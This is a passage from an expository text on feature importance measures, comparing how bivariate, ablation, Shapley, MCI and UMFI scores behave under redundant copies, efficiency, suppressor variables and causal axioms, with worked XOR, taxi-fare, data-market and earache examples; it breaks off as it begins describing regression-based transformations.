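With ideal predictors, relabelling a feature's values doesn't change any score calculated from ν, because a predictor can convert the values back before using them. Covert and colleagues make this point about their own Shapley-based score, which is the same for gene counts and their logarithms. With real learners, a feature and its relabelled copy can get different estimated scores, because a linear regression on counts, for example, fits differently from one on logarithms.

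The implication fails for scores that depend on units, such as the slope of a straight line fitted to Y using f alone. This score is redundancy-invariant because it does not depend on any other column, but the slope for height is 2.54 times as large when height is measured in inches rather than centimetres.

Causal knowledge can also be used to give a feature and its copy different scores. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, discuss a variant of the Shapley value proposed by Frye and colleagues. It averages only over some orders of the features, such as those where causes come before their effects. If an analyst adds a copy that is known to be an effect of the original, the copy gets zero and the existing scores stay the same. But if the data contain the copy first, adding the original drops the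 copy's score to zero.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) also uses symmetry, in this case for explaining single predictions. It includes an axiom against systematically favouring one of two perfectly redundant features. Adding a fixed bonus to the score of one of them violates this axiom but leaves the explanation just as stable under small changes to the input, so a stability test would not detect the bias.

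### How a redundant feature can raise MCI

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, let Z = X₁ XOR X₂, and let the outcome Y equal X₁. Any two of the three features determine the third. With mutual information as ν, the values are:

| Known features | ν in bits |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| X₁ | 1 |
| X₂ | 0 |
| Z | 0 |
| X₁ with X₂ | 1 |
| X₁ with Z | 1 |
| X₂ with Z | 1 |
| all three | 1 |

This is the one-time pad from cryptography. X₁ is the message, X₂ is a random key, and Z is the encrypted message. The key and the encrypted message are each useless alone, but together they reveal the message.

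If the data contain only X₁ and X₂, the MCI of X₂ is 0, because X₂ adds nothing by itself or to X₁. Adding Z to the data raises the MCI of X₂ to 1, because X₂ adds 1 bit to Z. This is the largest score possible here, since no gain can exceed ν(F). Z is a function of X₁ and X₂, so MCI violates redundancy invariance.

Since MCI satisfies the elimination axiom, a redundant feature can never lower an MCI score. Every violation is therefore an increase.

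MCI satisfies duplication invariance, which Catav and colleagues prove by substitution. Suppose g is a copy of f₁, and the best context for some other feature f contains g. Replacing g with f₁ leaves the gain unchanged, and the new context contains only original features, so adding g cannot raise the score of f. It cannot raise the score of f₁ either, because f₁ adds nothing to a context that already contains its copy.

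The substitution also works if g is a lossless code for several features, such as one column that combines age and sex, because a context with this column is equivalent to one with both features. The substitution fails for Z because neither X₁ nor X₂ alone determines Z, and replacing Z with both of them puts X₂ into its own context, where it can add nothing.

The increase depends on losing information and does not require combining several features. Let a and k be independent fair bits, and let Y equal a. The data have two features, k and the pair W = (a, a XOR k), which is stored as a single column with four possible values. W determines Y, so k adds nothing once W is known, and k alone gives no information about Y. The MCI of k is therefore 0.

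We now add a third column V = a XOR k, which is W with its first half deleted. V alone gives no information about Y, but V and k together determine it, so the MCI of k rises from 0 to 1. Since V is a function of W alone, MCI would fail even a weaker axiom that covered only functions of one feature, such as rounding a number or merging categories.

The effect doesn't require XOR either. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent, normally distributed features with variance 1, let Y equal X₁, and let ν be explained variance. Adding the sum X₁ + X₂ as a third column raises the MCI of X₂ from 0 to 0.5, because the sum alone explains half the variance of Y and the sum with X₂ explains all of it. Analysts routinely add sums, differences and ratios to their data, so MCI scores can rise this way in practice. In the earlier disease example, adding weight to a data set with BMI and height would raise the MCI of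 height.

### Checking the other scores

When the data contain only X₁ and X₂, the bivariate, ablation, Shapley and MCI scores all give 1 to X₁ and 0 to X₂. After the analyst adds Z, no two of the four rules agree:

| Score with Z present | X₁ | X₂ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bivariate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| MCI | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bivariate score satisfies all three requirements, because it doesn't depend on other columns and a copy predicts Y exactly as well as the original. But scoring each feature alone also gives zero to both X₂ and Z, which together determine Y.

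The ablation score of X₁ falls from 1 to 0, since X₂ and Z can replace it. All three features now score zero, although they predict Y perfectly. Adding an exact copy of X₁ would also have reduced its score to 0, so the ablation score fails both invariance axioms. It satisfies symmetry because a feature and its exact copy always score zero.

X₁ adds 1 bit unless it comes last, so its Shapley value is 2/3. X₂ adds 1 bit only in the order Z, X₂, X₁, which is one of six, so its Shapley value is 1/6. Adding the redundant column changed both existing scores, so the Shapley value fails redundancy invariance.

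It fails duplication invariance too. Kumar and colleagues work through the case of two features A and B and an exact copy C of B. Without C, the score of B is half its gain when alone plus half its gain after A. With C present, B adds something only if it comes before C. B comes first in a third of the orders, and the order A, B, C accounts for another sixth. So the score becomes

$$\phi(B) = \tfrac{1}{3}\,\nu(\{B\}) + \tfrac{1}{6}\,\bigl[\nu(\{A,B\}) - \nu(\{A\})\bigr]$$

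C gets the same score, as symmetry requires. But both gains now have smaller weights than before, so B loses importance unless its score was already zero. The scores of B and C do not generally add up to B's old score either, because their sum weights the two gains by 2/3 and 1/3, while the old score weighted each by 1/2.

Kumar and colleagues apply this to fairness audits of single predictions. Suppose a non-sensitive feature C perfectly matches a sensitive attribute B. Two audits of effectively the same model can then produce different scores for B, depending on whether the auditor counts C as a separate feature.

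The results for all four scores are:

| Score | Duplication invariance | Redundancy invariance | Duplication symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bivariate | yes | yes | yes |
| Ablation | no | no | yes |
| Shapley | no | no | yes |
| MCI | yes | no | yes |

### Should redundant features change nothing?

Some researchers reject the idea that a feature should keep its credit when other features contain the same information. The score in *MCIR* (2026) is zero for a feature when its chosen neighbours determine it. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* allows that a practitioner may prefer to give less credit to largely redundant features.

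Janssen and colleagues argue that adding an exact copy of a feature creates no new opportunities for features to interact, so every other score should stay the same. They extend the argument to all redundant features, which they note are much more common than exact copies.

The extension is less convincing. Z adds nothing to the total information, but it creates a new useful pair, since X₂ and Z together reveal Y. Whether this should count depends on how the scientist will use the score. If she always has every column, Z changes nothing. But if she is deciding which measurements to request from another hospital, and that hospital records only Z, she needs X₂ to determine Y. A score based on subsets of columns, such as MCI, is better suited to that decision.

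Redundancy invariance also requires X₂ to receive the same score in {X₁, X₂} and {X₂, Z}, because the two sets hold the same information. In the first set, X₂ is random noise beside a perfect predictor, X₁. In the second, the outcome is the XOR of X₂ and Z. A score of zero would give X₂ no importance in the second set, where Z predicts nothing without it, while a positive score would give importance to noise in the first. A proof that some of the axioms cannot hold together starts from this conflict.

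## Why scores that sum to a fixed total break three of the axioms

A score is efficient if the features' scores always sum to ν(F). The Shapley value is the best-known example, but any score with a fixed total conflicts with the marginal contribution, elimination and redundancy invariance axioms. Two features are enough to show each conflict.

When Y is the XOR of two independent fair bits, each bit has an ablation score of 1, so the marginal contribution axiom requires each bit to score at least 1. The scores then sum to at least 2, but ν(F) is 1. The same conflict arises whenever the ablation scores sum to more than ν(F). In the AND-OR example, the ablation scores sum to 1.25 and ν(F) is 0.954.

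Elimination fails when a feature f with ν({f}) = c > 0 has an exact copy g. Efficiency gives either feature a score of c when it is the only one. When both are present, elimination requires each to score at least c, but efficiency requires their scores to sum to c.

Duplication invariance fails in the same example. It requires f to keep a score of exactly c when g is added to {f}, and g to keep a score of exactly c when f is added to {g}, so the total would again be 2c instead of c. Redundancy invariance includes duplication invariance, so it fails too. Of the four axioms for explaining data, only duplication symmetry can still hold, because an efficient score can give c/2 to each copy.

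Elimination can fail even when the features are not exact copies. An efficient score can satisfy elimination only if two features together are worth at least the sum of what each is worth alone. The two noisy reports of a fair bit described earlier are worth 0.53 bits each but only 0.74 bits together, so no efficient score can satisfy elimination for them.

### What copies do to Shapley values

Catav and colleagues show that this can make the most important feature rank last. In the AND-OR example, Y = f1 AND (f2 OR f3), the Shapley values are 0.65 for f1 and 0.15 each for f2 and f3. After they add three more copies of f1, each of the four copies scores 0.15 and f2 and f3 score 0.18 each, although Y still depends on the same three bits in the same way.

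Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, derive a formula that explains these numbers. Suppose there were n features originally, and m columns now hold the data of one of them. Together the m columns receive

$$\sum_{c=0}^{n-1} \frac{m\binom{n-1}{c}}{(n+m-1)\binom{n+m-2}{c}}\; z(c)$$

where z(c) is the feature's average gain when c of the other original features are already present. For f1, the three values of z are 0.549, 0.656 and 0.75. With one column, each has a weight of 1/3. With four columns, the weights are 2/3, 4/15 and 1/15, which gives a total of 0.59, or 0.15 per column.

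| Columns holding f1 | Score of each | Their total | Score of f2 and of f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

A copy of f1 adds information only if it comes before all the other copies. The first of four copies usually comes early in a random order, when few other features are present and f1 adds less than it does later, so even the total for f1 falls. f2 and f3 gain what f1 loses, because they now come after some copy of f1 more often. As the number of copies grows, the score of each copy approaches zero and the scores of f2 and f3 approach 0.20.

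Noisy versions of a feature have a similar effect. Recall the example in which Y equals X₁ and every other column has a correlation of 0.5 with X₁. Catav and colleagues point out that as the number of columns K grows, every Shapley value tends to zero, including that of X₁, which predicts Y perfectly. With explained variance as ν, m noisy columns are worth m/(m + 3), so X₁ adds 3/(m + 3) when it comes after them. X₁ is equally likely to come after 0, 1, …, K − 1 noisy columns, so its Shapley value is

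$$\phi(X_1) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=0}^{K-1}\frac{3}{m+3}$$

X₁'s share of the total is 0.48 for K = 10 and 0.11 for K = 100. With K = 100, the 99 noisy columns share the other 89%, although none of them adds anything once X₁ is known. X₁ still ranks first, but a scientist who saw only its score would think it was a weak predictor.

### When Shapley values satisfy elimination

The Shapley value satisfies elimination when no feature's gain shrinks as other features join. Game theorists call such a value function convex. If some features are deleted from a random order of all the features, the rest are still in random order. Each remaining feature has the same predecessors as before or fewer, so its gain is the same or smaller. This holds for every order, so the feature's Shapley value, which is its average gain over all orders, cannot rise when other features are removed.

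Game theorists know this combination of properties from *Population monotonic allocation schemes for cooperative games with transferable utility* (Sprumont, 1990). A population monotonic allocation scheme divides the value of every coalition among its members so that no member's share falls when the coalition grows. In feature importance terms, it satisfies efficiency and elimination for every subset of F. *Population-Monotonicity of the Nucleolus on a Class of Public Good Problems* (Sonmez, 2014) credits Sprumont with proving that the Shapley value gives such a scheme in every convex game.

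The value function in the original AND-OR example is convex because the features are independent. Removing f3 lowers the Shapley value of f1 from 0.65 to 0.60 and that of f2 from 0.15 to 0.10, which the elimination axiom allows. Adding a single copy of a useful feature makes the value function non-convex, because the copy has value on its own but adds none when the original is already included.

In convex games, some efficient rules lower a player's payoff when another player joins, which the Shapley value never does. In a four-player convex game given by Sonmez, adding player 4 lowers player 1's payoff from 0.67 to 0.50 under the nucleolus, a rule that keeps the most dissatisfied coalition as satisfied as possible. Under the Shapley value, player 1's payoff rises from 0.67 to 0.75. *Population monotonic solutions on convex games* (2000) reports that the Dutta–Ray solution also never lowers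 existing players' payoffs in convex games.

For some value functions that are not convex, an efficient score can still satisfy elimination, but it may treat features with identical roles differently. Let Y = f1 XOR f2 and let g be a copy of f1. Every set that provides information about Y contains f2, so a rule can give f2 the entire value of each set and give the other features nothing. Adding features never lowers any feature's score, so the rule satisfies elimination. But it gives f1 nothing even when f1 and f2 are the only features and their roles are identical.

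If f2 also has a copy h, no rule works at all. An inequality from Norde and Reijnierse (1999), in *A dual description of the class of games with a population monotonic allocation scheme*, shows why. Efficiency and elimination together require

$$\nu(f_1, f_2, g) + \nu(f_2, g, h) \;\ge\; \nu(f_1, f_2) + \nu(f_2, g) + \nu(g, h)$$

By efficiency, each value is the sum of its members' scores. Each score on the right also has a counterpart on the left, for the same feature in a larger set, and elimination requires that counterpart to be at least as large. The left side should therefore be at least as large as the right, but it is 2 bits and the right side is 3. Izquierdo, Montes and Rafels report in *Population Lorenz-Monotonic Allocation Schemes for TU-games* that Sprumont proved a similar result for markets: no way of dividing the gains meets both requirements when there are at least two sellers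 and two buyers and every seller-buyer pair can gain from trade.

The Shapley value can also violate the marginal contribution axiom in a convex game. In such a game, a feature's gain never shrinks as other features are added, so its ablation score is its largest gain. The Shapley value is an average of all the feature's gains, so it is lower than the ablation score unless the gains are all equal. When gains shrink as features are added, as with noisy measurements of the same thing, the ablation score is the smallest gain. The Shapley value then satisfies marginal contribution but violates elimination.

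An efficient score can satisfy both axioms only when each feature adds the same amount in every context. Together, the axioms require each score to be at least the feature's MCI, and the MCI scores sum to ν(F) only if every gain equals the MCI of the feature added. In that case, features neither complement nor replace each other, and the bivariate, ablation, Shapley and MCI scores are equal.

### Sharing a fare

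Efficiency makes more sense when there is a bill to split. *Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) describes three passengers who live along one taxi route. A ride to the first home costs 3, to the second 7 and to the third 10, and a shared ride costs as much as its longest trip. Under the Shapley value, the passengers split the cost of each stretch of road equally among those still in the car, so they pay 1, 3 and 6, which adds up to the fare of 10. Under MCI, they would pay 3, 7 and 10, for a total of 20, twice the fare.

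The argument for elimination also reverses when people share a bill. The third passenger pays 10 alone and 6 with the others, which is why people share taxis. Sonmez studies airlines that share the cost of a runway, where the longest runway needed determines the cost. Population monotonicity then requires that a new airline never raise the others' fees.

Fryer and colleagues use the taxi example to argue against choosing features by their Shapley values. If the three passengers are features and the fares are predictive power, the third feature achieves 10 alone and the other two add nothing to it. Someone who wants a small model should keep only the third feature, but the Shapley value gives the other two 4 of the 10 points because it credits them for what they add to sets that nobody would choose. Fryer and colleagues also object that efficiency makes the scores sum to the value of the full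 model. If extra features make a real model worse, a smaller model can be worth more than that sum.

### Paying for data

Data markets also have to divide a payment. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes a market that uses Shapley values to reward each party in proportion to how useful its data is for training the other parties' models. The market's designers treat the fact that data can be copied for free as a central difficulty.

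Suppose two sellers offer the same data. Under the Shapley value, each receives half of the revenue. If one lists a second copy under another name, each of the three identical listings earns a third, so she receives two thirds. Han and colleagues call a payment rule replication robust if a seller can never earn more in total by copying her listing. They prove that when gains shrink as more data arrives, copying never lowers a seller's total Shapley payment. In the AND-OR example, where gains grow, the owner of f1 would lose money by copying it.

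The two-seller problem arises under any rule that pays out all the revenue and treats identical listings equally, not just the Shapley formula. Such a rule must pay half the revenue to each of two identical listings and a third to each of three. If listings cannot be traced to their owners, avoiding the problem means giving up either equal treatment or the fixed total.

Replication-robust versions of the Shapley value usually don't sum to the full total. One such rule multiplies each seller's Shapley value by a penalty that depends on how similar her data is to everything else on sale. If the penalty halves a listing's payment once for every other identical listing, the two sellers earn a quarter of the revenue each. A seller who adds a copy then earns a sixth in total, so she earns less by copying. But the payments add up to only half of the revenue before the copy is added and a quarter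 afterwards.

Han and colleagues also study the Banzhaf value, which is the average of a player's gains over all sets of the other players, with each set weighted equally. The players' Banzhaf values do not always sum to ν(F). With these values, one extra copy leaves the seller's total unchanged, and a second reduces it to three quarters of the original amount.

MCI would be a terrible payment rule. It satisfies both duplication invariance and duplication symmetry, so a seller could double her income by listing her data twice. Duplication is harmless when MCI measures how much information a gene can provide about a disease, because nobody has to pay for the second score. Whether the duplication axioms are appropriate therefore depends on the purpose of the score, just as it does for efficiency.

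### Should an explanation add up?

Efficient scores remain popular for explanation, even though there is no bill to divide. They let an analyst report that a feature accounts for 30% of a model's predictive power, which MCI does not. Kumar and colleagues doubt that such shares match what people want from an explanation. They discuss a beetle species whose wings grow longer at certain temperatures if the beetle has either of two mutations. When a beetle has both, people prefer to explain its long wings by the temperature, which was necessary, rather than by either mutation, since the other would have been enough. Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing the outcome among all three factors conflicts with this preference.

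For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley value gives the temperature 0.67 and each mutation 0.17. It ranks the temperature first, so the objection applies more to dividing credit than to the ranking. The mutations also matter together, because with neither of them the wings would be short.

Researchers still design new efficient scores. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for single predictions. For each feature, it averages what the feature adds on its own and what the full set loses without it. It then divides the rest of the total equally among the features for which at least one of these two amounts is nonzero. With 50 features, this takes 102 subset values, compared with about 10¹⁵ for the exact Shapley value. On housing data, its scores came close to the exact Shapley values.

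Copies can affect this rule even more strongly. Applied to the XOR of two bits with mutual information as ν, it gives each bit 0.5. If the analyst adds a copy of f1, neither f1 nor its copy provides any information alone, and removing either one loses none. Both therefore score zero, and f2 receives the whole bit. The Shapley value of f1 falls only to 0.17. Hiraki and colleagues accept that their rule can give zero to features that do contribute, in exchange for less computation.

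Other critics think efficient scores give copies too much credit. Fryer and colleagues object to the symmetry axiom because someone choosing features needs only one of two near-copies. In one of their examples, features 2 and 3 are each worth 7 alone and 7 together, while feature 1 is worth nothing alone but raises the value to 10 when combined with either or both of the others. The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4. Choosing the two highest-scoring features therefore gives features 2 and 3, which are worth 7, although feature 1 with either of them is worth 10. Dropping efficiency, as MCI does, does not solve this problem, because the MCI scores are 3, 10 and 10 and would lead to the same choice.

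*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) makes a similar complaint about scores for whole models. It calls a model redundant if a fixed weighted mixture of the other models reproduces its responses. It shows that such a model can still have a positive Shapley value, and concludes that the Shapley value is suited to sharing rewards but cannot identify what can be removed without loss. Its objection is that something replaceable receives any credit, whereas Catav and colleagues object that a copy takes credit away from the original. Both objections apply when a feature worth c and its copy get c/2 each.

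## Whether a feature unrelated to the outcome can earn importance

Some features improve predictions of the outcome only when combined with other features, unlike copies and substitutes, which predict it on their own. The marginal contribution axiom can require a positive score for a feature that helps only in combination, even if that feature has no causal link to the outcome. Janssen and colleagues reject the axiom for this reason.

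### Earaches and cancer

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. A path is a chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A collider is a variable that two arrows on a path point into, such as C in A → C ← B. A path without a collider is open, which means it can create an association between the variables at its ends. A collider blocks the path, but learning the collider's value opens it. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) describes two assumptions that connect graphs to data. Under the causal Markov condition, variables with no open path between them are independent. Faithfulness is the converse, that variables are independent only if there is no open path between them.

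Harel and colleagues use this graph:

cancer ← smoking → gum chewing ← earache

Smoking causes cancer and leads people to chew more gum. Doctors recommend gum to people with earaches. A researcher has data on gum chewing and earaches but not on smoking. Gum chewing alone predicts cancer, because smokers chew more. Earaches don't predict cancer on their own, but they improve the prediction once the researcher knows who chews gum, because someone who chews a lot of gum without an earache is probably a smoker.

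To put numbers on this, let S be how much a person smokes and E how severe their earaches are, both independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Let gum chewing be G = S + E and let the outcome be Y = S. With explained variance as ν:

- ν(E) = 0, because earaches are independent of smoking.
- ν(G) = 1/2. Half the variation in gum chewing comes from smoking, and the best prediction from G is G/2.
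- ν(E, G) = 1, because G − E equals S exactly.

Earache adds nothing when it comes first and 1/2 when it comes after gum chewing. The scores are therefore:

| Score | Earache | Gum chewing |
|---|---|---|
| Bivariate | 0 | 1/2 |
| Ablation | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| MCI | 1/2 | 1 |

Earache's score can be much higher. If the variance of E is v instead of 1, gum chewing alone explains 1/(1 + v) of the variance of Y, and earache adds the remaining v/(1 + v). With v = 9, earache has an MCI of 0.9 out of 1, although it is still independent of cancer.

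Recording smoking as a third feature would only partly solve the problem. Smoking predicts Y perfectly, so earache's ablation score falls to 0. Its Shapley value falls to 1/12, because earache now adds something only in the order gum, earache, smoking. Its MCI stays at 1/2, because earache still adds 1/2 to gum chewing alone. Any other score that satisfies the marginal contribution and elimination axioms must also give earache at least 1/2.

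### Suppressor variables

Features like earache are called suppressor variables, because a model can use them to suppress noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model that also uses age can predict the disease better, by comparing each patient's reading with what is normal at that age.

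Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simplified model, the reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the others, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but both raise the reading. Suppose the reading is 130. After a light breakfast (C = 20), the probability of diabetes is about 99%. After a heavy one (C = 100), it is below 0.1%, because the food explains the reading.

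Shapley values for single predictions therefore associate a large breakfast with a lower risk of diabetes. Martin and Haufe point out that it would be absurd to conclude that one large breakfast protects against the disease. They argue that a feature like C should get no importance.

### The blood relation axiom

Janssen and colleagues turn this intuition into an axiom. They call a feature blood related to Y if one of the two causes the other, directly or through other variables, or if they share a cause. The blood relation axiom requires

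$$\mathrm{Imp}_F(f) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f \text{ is blood related to } Y$$

The causal graph used to determine whether a feature is blood related to the outcome includes unmeasured variables. Gum chewing is blood related to cancer because smoking causes both, so its score must be positive. Earache must score zero because it shares no common cause with cancer, neither causes the other, and the only path between them goes through a collider.

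Janssen and colleagues, following the statistician Ulrike Grömping, argue that observational data cannot be used to reserve importance for features that cause the outcome. If X causes Z and Z causes Y, then X and Y are associated but become independent once Z is known. The same is true if Z causes both X and Y. The data can look identical in the two cases, although X causes Y only in the first.

The blood relation and marginal contribution axioms contradict each other even without any other axiom. When earache and gum chewing are the only features, earache must score at least 1/2 under the marginal contribution axiom but 0 under the blood relation axiom.

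Janssen and colleagues keep the blood relation axiom because they regard earache as noise in the measurement of gum chewing, and think a scientist who wants to understand cancer should not be directed to earache. Their score, UMFI, gives earache zero importance in this example.

### Association or usefulness

A defender of marginal contribution can reply that earache does improve the prediction. A model that uses gum chewing alone predicts G/2, so it overestimates the risk of people who chew gum because their ears hurt. For people with E = 2, the average prediction is 1, but their true average is 0. Adding earache removes this error. The diabetes example supports the same reply, since a doctor who ignored breakfast would misdiagnose many patients.

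This gain is real, unlike the importance that some other methods give to unrelated features. Ewald and colleagues construct two identical columns, X₁ and X₂, both independent of Y, and a model that predicts X₁ − X₂, which is always zero. Shuffling the values of X₁ breaks the match between the columns and raises the squared error from 1 to 3, which gives X₁ an importance of 2. This score comes entirely from feeding the model combinations of values that never occur in the data. All four scores in the table above would give X₁ zero, because neither column improves the best possible prediction.

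Haufe and colleagues accept that removing noise is as important for a model as combining separate pieces of information, but they object to what people infer from the scores. They propose that a feature should receive importance only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, and argue that the usual purposes of explanation depend on this. A scientist looking for new disease genes would waste time on a suppressor, and treating earaches would not prevent cancer. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex might suspect discrimination, even though the model may be using sex to remove its influence from another feature. The 2021 definition in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* also requires an important feature to be statistically dependent on the outcome.

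The same requirement would give zero importance to both bits when Y = f1 XOR f2, although they may be the only causes of Y. Earache and f1 are alike in their associations, since each is independent of the outcome but becomes informative when another feature is known.

The dispute is therefore about whether importance means association with the outcome or usefulness in the presence of other features. Someone using gum chewing to predict cancer should also collect data on earaches, but someone looking for biological links to cancer should not be interested in earaches. Blood relation suits the second purpose better, but it doesn't identify what to change, because it gives gum chewing a positive score even though banning gum would prevent no cancers.

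Martin and Haufe propose a way to treat earache and f1 differently. They calculate what a feature would add to others if someone set the values of those others instead of observing them. If everyone had to chew the same amount of gum, earache would carry no information about smoking, so it gets zero. If both bits cause Y, f1 would still determine Y after someone set f2, so f1 gets credit. But this calculation requires the causal graph, which the researcher often doesn't know.

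### Three conditions for a score of zero

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, suggest comparing notions of importance by asking when each one counts a feature as irrelevant. They don't think that any single notion is correct for every purpose. Three conditions matter for the dispute over earache:

- The feature adds nothing to any subset of the other features. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero in this case.
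- The feature is independent of the outcome.
- The feature has no causal link to the outcome, meaning that the two are not blood related.

They give different answers for simple examples:

| Feature | Adds nothing to any subset | Independent of Y | No causal link to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A column of random numbers | yes | yes | yes |
| Earache, with gum chewing in the data | no | yes | yes |
| f1, when f1 and f2 cause Y = f1 XOR f2 | no | yes | no |
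| f1 in the same case, if nobody recorded f2 | yes | yes | no |
| Gum chewing | no | no | no |

If ν is mutual information, a feature that adds nothing to any subset must be independent of Y, since the empty set is one of the subsets. A feature with no causal link to Y must also be independent of Y, by the causal Markov condition. The table shows that neither converse is true.

The four scores in the earache example are zero under three different conditions. The Shapley value and MCI are zero exactly when a feature adds nothing to any subset, because gains are never negative and so cannot cancel. The bivariate score, measured in bits, is zero exactly when the feature is independent of Y. The ablation score is zero when the feature adds nothing to all the others together, which can happen even if the feature is a cause of Y. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, X causes M and M alone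 determines Y, so X adds nothing once M is known.

A feature's importance also depends on the choice of loss. Raskutti and colleagues note that squared error detects only changes in the average outcome. Suppose a gambler bets on fair coin tosses and the data contain only the size of each bet. Larger bets make the winnings more variable but leave the average at zero. Bet size therefore scores zero when ν is explained variance, but has a positive score when ν is mutual information.

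None of the four scores tests for a causal link. Raskutti and colleagues use a narrower causal condition than Janssen and colleagues do. They call a feature causally irrelevant if setting its value would not change the distribution of the outcome. Gum chewing is causally irrelevant to cancer in this sense, although the two are blood related. Raskutti and colleagues show that when an experimenter assigns a feature at random, it is causally irrelevant exactly when it is independent of the outcome. Without random assignment, the two conditions can differ, as they do for gum chewing, which is not independent of cancer.

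### Why data alone cannot settle it

No score calculated only from data can satisfy the blood relation axiom for every possible distribution. Three bits are enough to prove this:

1. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits that together cause Y = X₁ XOR X₂. X₁ is a cause of Y, so the axiom requires it to have a positive score.
2. Now let X₁ and Y be independent fair bits that together cause X₂ = X₁ XOR Y. The only path between X₁ and Y goes through the collider X₂, so the axiom requires X₁ to score zero.
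3. In both cases, each bit is the XOR of the other two, and the same four combinations of values occur with probability 1/4 each. A score calculated from the data must therefore give X₁ the same number in both cases, but that number cannot be both positive and zero.

More data would not help, because the two distributions are identical. Marx and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a wider class of cases, in which three variables are independent in pairs but not all together. One of the three must be a collider between the other two, but the data don't show which. Noise does not help either, because the distribution is still symmetric in all three bits if a biased coin sometimes flips the one that the other two cause.

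Even a randomised experiment on X₁ would not distinguish the two graphs. Nothing causes X₁ in either graph, so assigning it at random leaves the distribution unchanged. The researcher would have to set X₂ instead. Y would then still equal X₁ XOR X₂ in the first graph, but in the second it would be independent of X₁, even given X₂.

The earache example has the same ambiguity. Suppose earaches make people chew gum, so that G = E + N, where N is independent noise with variance 1. Suppose also that gum causes cancer while earaches directly prevent it, with Y = G − E. The two effects of earaches cancel, leaving Y = N. The joint distribution of E, G and Y is the same as in the original example, but now earache is a cause of cancer and must have a positive score.

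Marx and colleagues describe a well-known case of such cancellation. Birth control pills can raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled exactly, taking the pill would be independent of thrombosis despite affecting it.

Faithfulness rules out these cases by assumption. Because earaches are not associated with cancer, a researcher who assumes faithfulness can conclude that they do not cause it. Under the causal Markov condition and faithfulness, a feature is blood related to the outcome exactly when the two are associated. The bivariate score, measured in bits, then satisfies the axiom, and Janssen and colleagues prove that UMFI does too if the data are also normally distributed. They do not claim that any method can satisfy all their axioms in every situation.

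The faithfulness assumption excludes the XOR of two fair bits, because every graph that fits this distribution has an arrow between two independent variables. The assumption therefore makes the blood relation axiom achievable by excluding the clearest example of why features should be examined in combination.

Exact violations may be rare in practice. Marx and colleagues report that they have probability zero in linear models with normally distributed noise, and in models with discrete variables, if the effect strengths are drawn at random. Janssen and colleagues cite simulations in which sparse graphs with normally distributed variables were generally faithful. But Marx and colleagues add that apparent violations are surprisingly common in finite samples.

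A small change to XOR shows why. Let f1 and f2 be independent bits that each equal 1 with probability 0.51, and let them cause Y = f1 XOR f2. Then Y is 1 for 51% of people with f1 = 0 and 49% of people with f1 = 1. The features and the outcome satisfy faithfulness, so f1 is associated with Y, but its bivariate score is only about 0.0003 bits. The researcher would need about 10,000 people for the expected difference between the groups to reach two standard errors. If she also recorded f2, a few dozen people would be enough to show that f1 and f2 together determine Y.

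## Removing dependence before measuring: ultra-marginal feature importance

The bivariate score misses f1 in the XOR example because f1 is useless alone. Scores that measure what a feature adds to the others detect f1, but they also assign importance to earache. Janssen and colleagues designed ultra-marginal feature importance, or UMFI, to avoid both problems. To score a feature f, the analyst transforms the other features so they no longer depend on f, then measures how much f adds to the transformed features.

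The transformation comes from research on fairness in AI. Someone who predicts whether offenders will reoffend may want predictors that contain no information about race. Other columns may reveal race even after the race column is deleted, so researchers developed ways to alter those columns until they are independent of race. UMFI uses the same methods with f in place of race.

### The definition

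Let S_f be the transformed features. Janssen and colleagues call the transformation optimal if it meets three conditions:

- S_f is a function of the features in F, so the transformation adds no outside information.
- S_f is independent of f. This applies to all the transformed features taken together, not just to each one separately.
- S_f and f together provide as much information about Y as F does, so I(Y; S_f, f) = I(Y; F).

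The score is then

$$\mathrm{UMFI}_F(f) = \nu(S_f \cup \{f\}) - \nu(S_f)$$

The transformation may use f itself. For example, if f is a child's age, S_f could contain her height minus the average height for her age.

Because an optimal transformation loses no information about Y, the first term equals ν(F). UMFI therefore equals ν(F) minus the value of the other features after the transformation, while the ablation score subtracts their value before it. This difference matters when features overlap. For example, if f has an exact copy, the ablation score of f is zero. Removing the copy's dependence on f turns the copy into a constant, so the UMFI score of f still includes the value of the information they share.

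UMFI can also combine gains that MCI counts only separately. In the earlier example, f1 consists of the fair bits A and B, f2 consists of B and C, and Y consists of B and A XOR C. MCI gives f1 only 1 bit. UMFI first removes from f2 what it shares with f1, which leaves only C. C alone provides no information about Y, but C and f1 together determine both bits of Y, so f1 scores 2 bits.

### Regression and optimal transport

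Janssen and colleagues use two methods to remove dependence. The simpler one is linear regression:

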